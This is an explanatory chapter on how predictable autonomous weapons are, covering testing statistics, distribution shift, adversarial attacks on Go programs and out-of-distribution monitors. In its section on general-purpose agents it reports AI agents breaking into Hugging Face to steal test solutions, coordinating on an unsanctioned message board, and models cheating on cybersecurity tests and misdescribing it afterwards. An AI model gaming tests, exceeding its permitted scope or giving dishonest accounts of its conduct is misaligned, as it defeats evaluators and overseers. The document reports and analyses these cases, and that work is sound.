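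A system that can answer in words may not answer honestly when asked what it is trying to do. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. The system may instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. The two kinds of answer are identical in training, just as the two objectives could not be told apart in the 100 sorties.

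### A simulated dogfight and an imaginary drone

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winner, built by the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The agents favoured head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

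Observers could have predicted the agents' behaviour better from what the contest rewarded, shooting down the opponent, and the information the agents had, including the opponent's exact position, than by assuming they would fly like well-trained pilots. No pilot's life was at risk in the simulator. Whether this was specification gaming depends on the intended objective. The rule protects pilots in training, and an air force might welcome the tactic in a real fight. But if DARPA had wanted a program that could safely practise alongside human pilots, the coded objective would have omitted part of what it wanted.

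A more famous example is a thought experiment that was reported as a real simulation. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. After news outlets reported the story, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a test.

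The story is therefore no evidence of how often weapons would behave this way, but it does show how to turn a worry about objectives into conditions that a reviewer can check. For the drone to act as described, its software would have to be able to link the operator to lost points, it would have to be able to attack the operator, and its training or planning would have to cover such an attack. A general planner that can choose its own targets might meet all three conditions, but the rule-based munition meets none, because its software contains nothing that represents an operator.

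### Evidence from general-purpose agents

Most of the 2026 evidence of systems pursuing a score by forbidden means concerns general-purpose AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These agents are not weapons, and most of the tests took place on computer networks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's early account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

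METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours and spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' motive was to learn how the scoring worked. Looking for the solutions and trying to understand the scorer would each explain the break-in, but they suggest different precautions. Storing the solutions somewhere else might have prevented the first but not the second.

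Even the better-supported motive does not apply to every agent. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and some 700 joined the attack, but a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Investigators also had trouble establishing what the agents did, because 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The inference rule takes the actions as known, so false records can lead to the wrong objective even if the reasoning is sound.

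The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated at least once in cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly banned. It had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treated its counts as minimums because its automated monitor could miss cases. The article also reports that when the testers asked the models afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence of its objective in practice as well as in theory.

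None of these results applies directly to a weapon, because the agents could write programs and try almost any approach, whereas a munition can do little except steer and detonate. The results become more relevant as designers give weapons more general software and more ways to complete a mission.

### Does talk of goals mislead?

Critics object that this vocabulary makes machines seem human. People who hear that a drone "wants" to destroy a target may expect it to have common sense, and to hold fire when a soldier surrenders or a school bus stops beside a tank. They may also imagine that it feels resentment or ambition, as some readers of Hamilton's story probably did. Operators form their own ideas of what a system is trying to do, so the wording in a manual or briefing can affect how they supervise it.

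Dennett replies that this kind of humanising is "conceptually innocent". The observer assumes only that the system takes in information and acts rationally towards some goal, and need not assume that it shares any human feelings or values. Observers can choose whether to adopt this stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, judged by whether its predictions come true.

The reply is convincing when the goal is stated precisely enough that the statement could prove wrong. "Attack the strongest transmitter" allows a definite prediction about the valley with the weather radar, but "defeat the enemy" does not, and listeners will assume the restraint they would expect of a person. The dogfight gives some support to both sides, since people who pictured a human pilot would have been misled, but people who reasoned from the score would have predicted the system's behaviour fairly well.

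Any assessment of how well this method predicts behaviour must also count its failures. Dennett himself warned that such predictions are "very precarious", because they depend on the assumed goals and information and on the system being well designed. They cannot predict that a fuze will fail, or that a camera will mistake a tractor for a tank in unfamiliar terrain. In the second case, the software may pursue the right objective and still attack the wrong object.

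### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Whether general-purpose models are reliable enough for weapons became a legal and political issue in 2026. Anthropic sought assurances from the US Department of Defense that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had co-written the boat-race article ten years earlier, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence but argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. The government refused any restrictions, insisting on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

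The government also made a reliability argument, telling the courts that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander has good reason to worry about a weapon whose supplier could change how it behaves, because earlier test results might no longer apply. But any supplier that controls updates raises the same concern, and it does not address Amodei's point about how the models behave when nobody interferes with them. Amodei's claim was a general judgement about frontier models rather than the result of a weapons test.

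The courts have not decided whether Claude is reliable enough for such use. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

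## How much can testing show before deployment?

Testers measure what a weapon does instead of deducing it from the weapon's rules or assumed objective. They usually begin with single components on a bench and finish with ordinary troops using the whole weapon in conditions close to those of war. The later stages are more realistic but slower and more expensive, so testers can run far fewer trials.

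For the radar-hunting munition, engineers would first play recorded signals into the receiver and count the wrong matches. They can test thousands of recordings in a day, but this will not show what happens when the receiver works with a navigation unit that runs half a second late. A simulation connects the software to a model of the airframe, the terrain and the transmitters in the area, so it can expose such faults and let engineers try situations too dangerous to stage. Field trials fly a real munition over a test range, where vibration or radio reflections off a hillside may produce effects that nobody included in the model. In operational tests, soldiers plan the sorties and launch the munition themselves, often against troops who play the enemy. These tests can show that crews misread the display or choose search areas the designers never expected.

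Learned components need extra precautions, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and check it on a third. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes a familiar test, it may suit only that test. Testers therefore hold back an independent dataset, which shares no examples with the other three and which developers never see. Under the manual, testers also assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside the conditions in which it should perform well, which comes close to measuring operational predictability directly.

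### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose each flight of the munition ends in an unintended engagement with probability p, independently of the other flights. The chance that n flights all pass without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After n clean flights, testers can ask how large p could be before such a clean run would have been surprising. If they count anything with a chance below 5 per cent as surprising, they solve

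(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at one flight a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 2.7 years |
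| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 82 years |

Testers cannot conclude from the limit alone that p has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/n. They would also need to say how probable different failure rates seemed before the trials, as in the Bayesian calculation about the munition's objective. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After 3,000 flights with one unintended engagement, testers could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

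In 2003, Patriot missiles hit about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To rule out a rate that high beforehand, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without an error, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

Counting encounters instead of flights can overstate how much a test shows. If the test range contains 50 civilian transmitters, 60 flights could produce 3,000 chances for a wrong match, but the munition would meet the same 50 transmitters each time. Even if no wrong match occurred, this would not show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for other transmitters. If the munition's receiver accepts one model of weather radar that the range does not have, the testers could fly there for years without finding out. A limit on the error rate holds only for the mix of conditions from which the testers drew their trials, and a war may involve others.

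### Making a few trials go further

Nobody could test every combination of forty yes-or-no conditions, but nine well-chosen tests can cover all four possible settings of every pair. This is a simple form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods the Department of Defense's manual recommends. It works well when one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. The launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 required three conditions, so tests designed to cover only pairs could have missed it. Nine tests also give almost no information about how often a fault will occur.

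Testers can also save trials by staging the difficult cases. Suppose a civilian transmitter is stronger than the military radar on 1 per cent of sorties. In 300 ordinary test flights, the munition would face this situation about three times. If testers arrange it on 100 flights and the munition never fails, the failure rate in that situation is below about 3 per cent. The situation then adds at most 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, to the overall failure rate. This calculation depends on knowing how often the situation will arise in war, and an enemy who discovers the weakness can make it arise more often.

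Simulation offers by far the largest number of trials. Suppose a simulator flies the munition a million times without a failure. The formula gives a limit of 3 in a million, but this is a limit on failures in the simulator. A real flight can fail only if the simulator would have shown a failure or if the simulator is wrong about that flight, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulator wrong)

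Testers need live flights to estimate the last term. If 100 live flights all match their simulated versions, the simulator could still be wrong in about 3 per cent of flights. That 3 per cent is ten thousand times the 3 in a million, and another million simulated flights would not reduce it.

Engineers can often improve on this pessimistic figure by checking parts of the simulator separately, such as its aerodynamic model against wind-tunnel data and its radio model against measured signals. A model of how an enemy crew will use its radar is much harder to validate. The manual requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its environment before they rely on it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, insisted in its introduction to the 2024 fiscal year that developers combine digital models with live data. Simulation is most useful for finding faults,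 because an engineer can confirm each suspected fault with one or two live trials. It provides much weaker evidence that no faults remain.

### Machine-learning pilots in a real fighter

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 for a DARPA programme that put machine-learning agents in control of the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights. The agents first flew defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose attacks against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour.

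Nobody fired a weapon in the X-62A's mock dogfights. Safety pilots sat in the aircraft with a switch that could turn off the AI agents, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the pilots never had to take over.

Twenty-one flights of one unchanged system without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 13 per cent. Even that limit is not justified here, because the team flew several agents and kept changing the software. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said in Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The programme was not trying to measure a failure rate. Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, declined to say how often the agents had won. According to Breaking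 Defense (2024), Valpiani also said that there was no way yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight.

The flights are good evidence that a careful team can move learned software from a simulator into a real aircraft without an accident, but they give a commander very little basis for predicting how the agents would behave with live missiles and no safety pilot.

### Why an update weakens earlier results

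The n in 3/n counts trials of one system. If engineers change the system after 3,000 flights without a failure, some of those flights may no longer be evidence about the weapon that will enter service. This happens with ordinary aircraft too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2025 that the Pentagon's evaluators could not use hundreds of hours of prototype flights to judge the operational effectiveness of the T-7A training jet, because the design had changed so much.

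When engineers change a weapon after testing it, how much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what they changed. If they rewrite the code for the munition's radio link and can show that it has no effect on target recognition, the receiver's test results remain valid. The effects of retraining a neural network are seldom so easy to isolate, because retraining can alter weights throughout the network. The retrained network may handle decoys better but make new mistakes on weather radars. The Department of Defense's manual warns that training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a weapon's computer, so even a change of hardware can require new tests.

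The usual remedy is regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests on the new version. Repeating tests on recorded signals is cheap and shows whether the software has lost an ability it used to have, but it will not reveal new errors on signals missing from the recordings. Live flights cost as much to repeat as they did the first time. If a supplier released a new version every month, testers would have to fly about 100 sorties a day without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 before the next version arrived. In practice, they have to rely on engineers' arguments about what has stayed the same, and those arguments are weakest for learned components. The manual requires programmes to decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests.

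### Accidents with drone boats

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat struck it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported that the captain of a support boat had been thrown into the water in a separate test weeks earlier. Neither accident involved an attack on a target.

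The causes are only partly established. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) summarises the Reuters findings as software problems, communication failures and human error, and mentions poor coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. Reuters relied on a dozen people familiar with the programme, so its evidence is weaker than the British board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado.

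The collision shows why testers put several systems in the water together. A trial of either boat alone could have gone well, because the danger arose only when one boat lay motionless in the other's path. It is better to discover this in a test than in a war, but uncrewed vessels can still endanger people during tests, as they did the captain who went overboard.

### US test policy since 2024

The manual took effect in December 2024 and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so its detailed rules do not apply to programs trained by reward or to the language models that the Pentagon now uses widely. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on the engineering tests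 that come earlier.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the manual, oversees operational tests of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 as an independent check on the armed services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) argued that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

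*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, includes staffing tables for the office that oversees weapons testing. The office's authorised civilian positions add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from lawmakers, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit for a higher starting figure of 126. The number of weapon programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staffing cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

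Several of the losses bear directly on autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that remaining staff described gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes radar-hunting munitions. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies. The directorate's deputy director had helped sponsor the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to test AI and systems that keep changing. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons.

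The GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case. Outsiders would now find such a case harder to spot. In their letter, the lawmakers complain that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

US policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It asked for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. These could include tests required only by a department manual, but not tests that Congress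 has written into law.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, also calls for rapid deployment but requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI, and separately ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) objects that the memorandum does not specify which office is responsible for making sure AI systems are reliable, or direct money to the task. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

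### Does faster fielding produce better evidence?

Supporters of faster fielding make a serious argument that field use can provide more evidence, under more realistic conditions, than testing. A test range supplies a few dozen or a few hundred trials under conditions the testers chose, while forces in the field may use a system thousands of times, against a real enemy, in the places where it has to work. The AI strategy accordingly calls for continuous experiments in which operators report problems within days and developers send out corrections. In *After DOT&E*, Jones sees the cuts as a chance to build a faster, less bureaucratic test system. DOT&E itself had argued for speed before the cuts, predicting in its 2024 slides that the side that improves its software most rapidly and reliably would have the advantage in future wars.

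Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which US forces used Claude to help generate and rank targets. The software was not an autonomous weapon, but the campaign shows how quickly a war produces cases to study. If investigators had checked 13,000 uses of a single unchanged system and found no failures, they could have put its failure rate below about 1 in 4,300.

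By the same equation, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once within 3,000 uses. On a test range, its first appearance might be a hit on an empty vehicle, but in combat it would be an unintended engagement that might kill people who had no say in the testing.

Combat also produces poor records. A munition that dives on a transmitter 40 km behind enemy lines may destroy the only evidence of what the transmitter was. If nobody checks, a strike on a civilian radar will probably be counted as a success, and the measured failure rate will be too low. Frequent updates spread thousands of uses over many versions, leaving less data on each. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a system when nobody has worked out how it fails.

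Quick feedback is therefore a much better argument for fielding mapping software than for fielding a weapon that attacks on its own. Forces can get some of that feedback on weapons with less danger. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, which could allow more trials before deployment. Forces could also fly the radar-hunting munition over real operational areas in the mode that only reports a match. Analysts could compare its reports with other intelligence, and a wrong match would appear in a log instead of causing a strike. Forces would still need live shots to test the final dive and the fuze.

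## Why does prediction fail under novel conditions?

Novel conditions are those not covered by a weapon's design, training data or tests. A learned system's measured accuracy holds only for inputs like the ones used to train and test it. Distribution shift is a statistical difference between those inputs and the ones the system receives in service. When it occurs, the software usually keeps running and producing scores, so operators may notice nothing until the weapon attacks the wrong object.

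Suppose the radar-hunting munition fails on 0.1 per cent of sorties under tested conditions. On 1 per cent of all sorties it meets an untested condition, in which it fails 30 per cent of the time. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.30 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 per cent, four times the tested rate. Three-quarters of the failures come from one sortie in a hundred. Even if engineers removed every failure under the tested conditions, the overall rate would fall only to 0.3 per cent.

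Only the 0.1 per cent comes from tests, and it is subject to statistical limits such as 3/n. The other two numbers are usually someone's judgement, and the forecast is very sensitive to them. If 5 per cent of sorties meet the untested condition instead of 1 per cent, the overall failure rate rises to 1.6 per cent.

### Weather, terrain and worn sensors

In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a drone simulator to generate aerial images of a city in different weather. They trained a program on 1,000 clear-weather images to find vehicles, pedestrians, buildings and vegetation. They scored it from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects it finds). The program scored 0.68 on new clear-weather images, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and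 falling leaves. On the hardest set, 16 per cent of its detections were correct. Programs trained on a single kind of bad weather, including falling maple leaves, scored at least 0.55 on the first mixed set, but none scored above 0.32 on the hardest.

Accuracy can also fall unevenly as conditions get worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to the same clear pictures of drones, taken from the ground. Between clear air and the thickest fog, the detector's score on a strict accuracy measure fell by 96 per cent, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. A tester who measured only the two extremes and assumed a steady decline between them would have greatly overestimated the detector's accuracy in moderate fog. Training on foggy pictures improved accuracy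 at every fog level but lowered the clear-air score by 9 per cent, and accuracy still collapsed in the thickest fog. The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were, so real fog might reduce accuracy less.

A commander may know that accuracy will fall but not which kind of error to expect. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that fog mainly made detectors miss drones and did not greatly increase false detections. In the simulated city, bad weather increased both kinds of error. If a munition that hunts radars fails to detect one, it wastes a flight, but a false detection may kill bystanders. A missed detection may be the deadlier error for a gun that protects a ship from missiles.

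Changes of place and equipment have similar effects. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon et al., 2025) lists road networks, urban layouts, vehicle types and camera angles among the differences that make aerial vehicle detectors less accurate in new regions. Radar images depend heavily on the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). Sensors also age. Testers may fly new munitions while troops launch ones stored for eight years, whose receivers no longer measure frequencies quite as they did.

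### Civilian objects missing from the data

A simple classifier has to assign every input to one of the classes it learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to match the features that distinguish trucks from cars, because nothing in its training required it to learn what dogs look like. In the same way, a network trained on military radars and a few civilian ones could give a new model of harbour radar a high score as a military radar.

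Prediction can fail even when engineers collect their training data carefully, because civilian life is too varied for any dataset to cover and keeps changing after the data is collected, especially in war. Colijn and Podar point out that the surroundings drift further from the training data the longer a conflict lasts, and that a change of uniform can disrupt a system's ability to recognise combatants. Pictures collected in peacetime may include many family cars but none with mattresses tied to the roof.

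### Enemies who adapt

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a weapon's weaknesses. In the calculation above, the untested condition arises on 1 per cent of sorties. If an enemy discovers it and creates it on half of all sorties, the same munition's failure rate rises from 0.4 to 15 per cent.

An adversary can create novel conditions by camouflaging its vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, scoring it from 0 to 100 on how well it located each vehicle and identified its type. The detector scored 86.6 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

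The researchers then used AI image editors to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. The best version raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, without making the detector worse on plain vehicles. Covering parts of the pictures with black bars raised the score to 62.6. The artificial camouflage helped most with foliage and netting. It didn't help with a specialised military type of camouflage until the researchers had tuned the editor on real examples. They tested only one detector, on 303 camouflaged pictures, but the result suggests that engineers can prepare for an adaptation they can foresee.

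Scharre tells a well-known story about evasion in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on the recollections of Phil Root, a DARPA official. It is an anecdote, not a published experiment. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like and little else. The anecdote gives no indication of how often such tricks would work, and Scharre cautioned that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023.

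The board game Go provides much better measurements of this failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained an opposing program against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won by drawing KataGo into positions where a large ring of KataGo's stones could be captured. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs. Anyone judging KataGo by its record against strong players would have wrongly expected it to beat this opponent.

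Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | Result against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|
| Add examples of the trap to KataGo's training | The original opponent never won, but after more training it won 92% of games |
| Alternate attack and defence for nine rounds | A new opponent won 81% of games, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much |
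| Replace the type of neural network | A retrained opponent won 78% of games with a version of the same trap |

Defending a Go program against any one fixed attack took few resources, which is encouraging for a force that can update its weapons between battles. The attackers could practise against a copy of the program as often as they liked, which an enemy may not be able to do. In other ways Go should favour the defender, because its rules never change, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the programs were already far stronger than people. A weapon has to deal with a much wider range of enemy actions.

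### When machines react to other machines

Other autonomous systems also create novel conditions, because each system's output becomes another's input. Suppose two hostile forces let software decide how many interceptor drones to launch. Side A launches 0.8 drones for each one it detects from side B, and side B launches 1.5 for each one from A. Each full exchange multiplies the number in the air by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If an exchange takes 30 seconds, the number grows about sixfold in ten exchanges, or five minutes.

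Side A's engineers cannot predict whether an incident will die down by testing only their own software, even if it responds with less force than it meets in every test. Each side has a response factor, the force it returns divided by the force it receives. The exchange fades only if the product of the two factors is below 1, and A does not know B's. If A's factor were 0.8 and B's were 1.2, the product would be 0.96 and the exchange would slowly fade. B can also change its factor overnight with a software update. Systems on the same side can interact unexpectedly too, as the US Navy's drone boats did when they collided in 2025.

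In a swarm, many units coordinate by reacting to one another, often without a central controller. Scharre compares this to the behaviour of ants, termites and bees. A unit's specification may state exactly how the unit responds to a neighbour's message, but the swarm's behaviour also depends on which messages the neighbours send and when.

Suppose twenty munitions search the same area. Each one attacks a signal that scores at least 0.8, but accepts 0.7 if a neighbour has already reported a match at the same place, because it treats that report as confirmation. A civilian weather radar in the area normally scores 0.75, but random noise lifts it above 0.8 on 2 per cent of flights, so a munition on its own would attack the radar that often. With twenty munitions, the chance that at least one scores it above 0.8 is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33 per cent. The others then accept their ordinary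 score of 0.75 and attack as well. Nearly the whole swarm therefore attacks the radar on about a third of missions, although every munition has followed its specification.

Engineers could discover this by simulating the whole swarm. They could also reverse the rule, so that no munition attacks until three have each scored the signal above 0.8. That would make mistaken attacks much rarer if noise affects each receiver separately, but it would not help if something about the radar causes every munition to score its signal too high.

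### One error across a fleet

Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same input. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together before anyone stops them. He recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testers had not discovered how the software would react to the date line, even though its location was well known.

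An average failure rate hides this danger. Suppose a force launches 100 munitions a day and the overall failure rate is again 0.4 per cent. If failures are independent, the force should expect one every two or three days and will practically never see ten in one day. Now suppose that on one day in a hundred, all 100 munitions meet the untested condition, perhaps a dust storm. The average is the same, but about 30 munitions fail on that day. If the storm comes on the last of the hundred days, commanders will have seen only about ten failures in 9,900 flights by then, and will have good reason to trust the weapon.

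Buying recognition software from several suppliers may help less than hoped. Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026) compared four neural network designs on 84,835 pictures of vehicles from seven Brazilian datasets in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*. Changing the type of scene affected accuracy more than changing the design did. Similarly, the trap in Go worked on programs from different developers and on a new type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these programs share the weakness because each was trained only against copies of itself.

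### Can a system recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Engineers can add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the weapon holds fire or refers the decision to a person. One common method flags an input when the classifier's scores don't clearly favour one class. Another measures how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples.

Conformal methods let engineers guarantee a false-alarm rate. Engineers give a strangeness score to, say, 999 familiar recordings that were not used for training. The monitor flags a new recording if it ranks among the 50 strangest of all 1,000. If the new recording comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the monitor flags it by mistake 5 per cent of the time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this rate is an average over many possible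 sets of familiar recordings. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to adjust the threshold so that a single set very probably meets the target.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that flagged 5 per cent of recordings at random would satisfy it, but would catch only 5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The share a real monitor catches depends on what the unfamiliar recordings look like, which engineers do not know in advance.

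Li and colleagues tested methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures on 14 image classifiers. With the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar pictures, methods based on the classifier's uncertainty also passed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. These methods flag pictures that the classifier cannot confidently assign to one known class, so they miss a dog that it confidently classifies as a truck. Methods based on distance can fail as well. With a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, one such method separated dogs from familiar pictures hardly better than chance, because the training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. Larger models and more data reduced these errors only slowly.

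Suppose the munition has a monitor that misses 60 per cent of novel conditions and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar sorties, and that it abandons any sortie the monitor flags. Over 10,000 sorties, using the failure rates from the start of this section:

| Conditions | Sorties | Flagged | Failures without the monitor | Failures with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 | 10 | 9 |
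| Novel | 100 | 40 | 30 | 18 |

The force gives up 535 sorties to prevent about 13 failures, and roughly twelve in every thirteen alarms are false. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume failures are no more common among the novel sorties the monitor misses than among those it catches. The misses are likely to include the confident errors, which are the most dangerous for a weapon that attacks when its score is high.

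A monitor can also check for gradual changes over many inputs. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the data can change drastically without any change in the statistics such a monitor relies on. Its example is a mathematical construction, and most real changes would probably affect those statistics at least slightly.

Monitors work in some cases. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that can decline to answer. On 311 pictures from a new source, it declined to classify 25 per cent of minivans, up from 2.4 per cent, with little increase in wrong answers. In the simulated city, Ngu and colleagues had software learn rules for rejecting implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On the hardest set, these rules raised the share of correct detections from 16 to 54 per cent while the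 program found almost as many real objects as before, but nearly half of the remaining detections were still wrong.

Holding fire is also less risky for some weapons than for others. A radar-seeking munition can fly on, but if a ship's gun holds fire because an incoming missile is unfamiliar, the missile may destroy the ship.

### Do people cope better?

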